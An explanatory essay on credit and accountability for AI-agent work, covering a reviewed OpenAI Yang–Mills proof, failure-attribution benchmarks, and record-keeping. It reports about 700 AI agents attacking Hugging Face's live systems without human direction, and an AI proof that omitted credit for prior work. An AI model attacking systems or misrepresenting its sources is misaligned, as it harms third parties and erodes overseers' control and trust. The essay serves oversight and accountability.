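In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This time OpenAI gave its material to outside experts and left publication to them. Five physicists, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, agreed to check whether the proof was correct and whether it credited earlier work fairly.

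*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) gives the committee's mixed verdict. OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. But the committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. The committee's statement of November 25 did not name that work, so readers can't judge from it how serious the omission was.

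Lean could not have caught the omission. A Lean proof lists every theorem it uses, but it needn't cite the paper that suggested the construction. An agent may also have learned an idea in training and be unable to identify its source. Someone who knows the field therefore has to check which published ideas the proof resembles, even when the agents never opened the papers.

The committee also caused controversy by withholding the proof while it worked. Its members argued that a short, fixed delay lets experts publish a result together with an account of what it establishes and who deserves credit for it. They conceded that their critics also had good arguments, and that the group that applies a policy on delays should not also set it. They therefore released all of OpenAI's remaining material that day, marked as unassessed and with the known problems noted, and asked for an open discussion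 among physicists, preferably led by a professional society.

A short delay to check who deserves credit seems sensible when an announcement will attract wide attention. Corrections rarely reach as many people as the first headline, and nobody is harmed if a theorem appears two weeks later. The delay should have a fixed end date, though, or the checkers could decide how long everyone else waits.

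### Finding the step that went wrong

A committee can assign credit later, but an overseer whose run has failed needs to know quickly what to repair. In 2025 Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues introduced Who&When, a benchmark that tests whether language models can find the cause of a failure in a team of agents. They collected logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems, and people marked the agent and the step at fault. The benchmark defines the step at fault as the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

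The best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time, but the right step only 14.2% of the time. Models did better at naming the agent when they read the whole log at once, and better at finding the step when they went through it one step at a time.

Other researchers soon improved on this. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) had a model guess the hidden cause, propose the smallest correction, and predict what would then have happened. This raised the share of correctly identified steps from about 17% to 47% on logs from automatically generated teams, and from 12% to 29% on longer logs from hand-built teams. *AgenTracer* (2025) trained a small model on failed runs replayed with one step corrected, and on successful runs with a fault inserted. This model did better than much larger general-purpose models.

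Those scores come from models that developers have long since replaced, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do now. An overseer can still use *AgenTracer*'s approach to test any current model, by inserting faults into successful runs and counting how often the model finds them.

An overseer can also replay a failed run. Suppose an agent blames the failure on step 40. The overseer restores the team to its state just before that step, corrects the step and runs the rest 20 times, then does the same without the correction. If 14 of the corrected runs succeed and only two of the others do, step 40 was probably a cause of the failure. One replay of each would prove little, because agents don't behave the same way every time.

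Replays can mislead when a team has made the same mistake twice. If two agents each enter the same wrong constant and either error is enough to ruin the result, correcting only one leaves the result wrong. An overseer who tests one correction at a time will therefore blame neither agent, just as neither finder of the lemma got credit under the removal test. The overseer should correct both errors together and look for a shared source, such as a faulty reference file.

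To fix an error, it is often more useful to know what caused it than which agent made it. If an agent misread an ambiguous instruction, a fresh copy will probably misread it too. Rewriting the instruction fixes the problem for every copy.

### Who answers for hundreds of copies

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described the attack as actions "that no human directed". Working out which of the 700 was to blame would be useful only for reconstructing what happened. Agents cannot pay compensation, and copies of one model in the same position tend to do the same thing, so if the first agent had been stopped, another might have started the attack.

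Large organisations have a similar difficulty, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands in 1980. So many officials contribute to a decision that nobody seems responsible for it. One answer is to ask what each person could have known and prevented. With AI agents, those people include the developer that trained the model, the overseer who launched the run and chose its permissions, and anyone who received a warning and could have stopped the run.

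The size of a run affects what its overseer should have expected. Suppose one agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing something harmful on a given day. That would be bad luck for somebody running a single agent, but somebody running 1,000 independent agents has a 63% chance of at least one such event every day and can't reasonably call it bad luck. If the agents are copies of one model, harmful days may be rarer but involve hundreds of agents at once. In both cases, before starting the agents, the overseer should limit what they can do.

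The developer can share responsibility with the overseer. A customer who follows the instructions and gives an agent modest permissions has no way to inspect the model's training. If the agent then does something the developer saw in its own tests and kept quiet about, the developer should answer for most of the harm. When the developer also runs the agents, as OpenAI did, there is no separate customer to share the responsibility.

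The person named as responsible for a run should be able to check its claims. Gusev and Bernal Neira write that someone who can't check a claim provides "a signature rather than a safeguard". The responsible person should also have the authority to stop the run, a quick way to do so, and a workload small enough that they can notice when it needs stopping. A run with thousands of agents probably needs several such people, each responsible for particular groups of agents, and one person above them who answers for the whole run.

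### What records to keep

Records could settle most of the disputed facts in the Navier–Stokes case. TNW lists three: which OpenAI products and plans Buckmaster and Alpöge used, whether OpenAI could train on their data, and what is in the agents' logs. An overseer can avoid a similar dispute by keeping the following records, in addition to the usual log and the list of what each result depends on.

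| Record | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|
| A dated note on why the team chose the problem, including any rumours or tips | Did someone else's unpublished work influence the choice? |
| Every human prompt, with its author and date | How much did people contribute? |
| The model version behind each agent, and the rules on which user data went into training | Could the model have learned from a rival's drafts? |
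| Summaries passed from one group of agents to another | Where did an idea start? |
| Published work that the result builds on, including work a specialist recognised afterwards | Who deserves credit outside the team? |
| Permissions, alarms and approvals, with the name of the person behind each | Who could have prevented the harm? |

The note on choosing the problem takes ten minutes to write, and no one can reliably reconstruct it later. The model version and the summaries shared between groups are easy to overlook. OpenAI moved its agents to a newer version of the model during the Navier–Stokes effort, and used Codex to combine the best ideas from each group and pass them on. Without a record of the version change and the summaries, nobody could tell which model produced an idea or which group produced it first.

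Someone other than the team should be able to confirm that the records are genuine. The team can make this possible without revealing secrets by depositing a digital fingerprint of each day's files with an outside organisation. If the team later releases the files, anyone can check them against the fingerprints. A match proves that nobody has altered the files, but not that they are complete, so after serious harm investigators need access to the original systems. A letter to OpenAI on the website of US congressman Casar's office complained that hand-picked investigators had only six days of supervised access to evidence about the Hugging Face incident. The investigators said they could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis.

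The team should also decide in advance how long to keep all its records. The Clay Mathematics Institute will take at least two years to decide who solved Navier–Stokes, and a company that deletes its logs after 90 days would have none left to show it.
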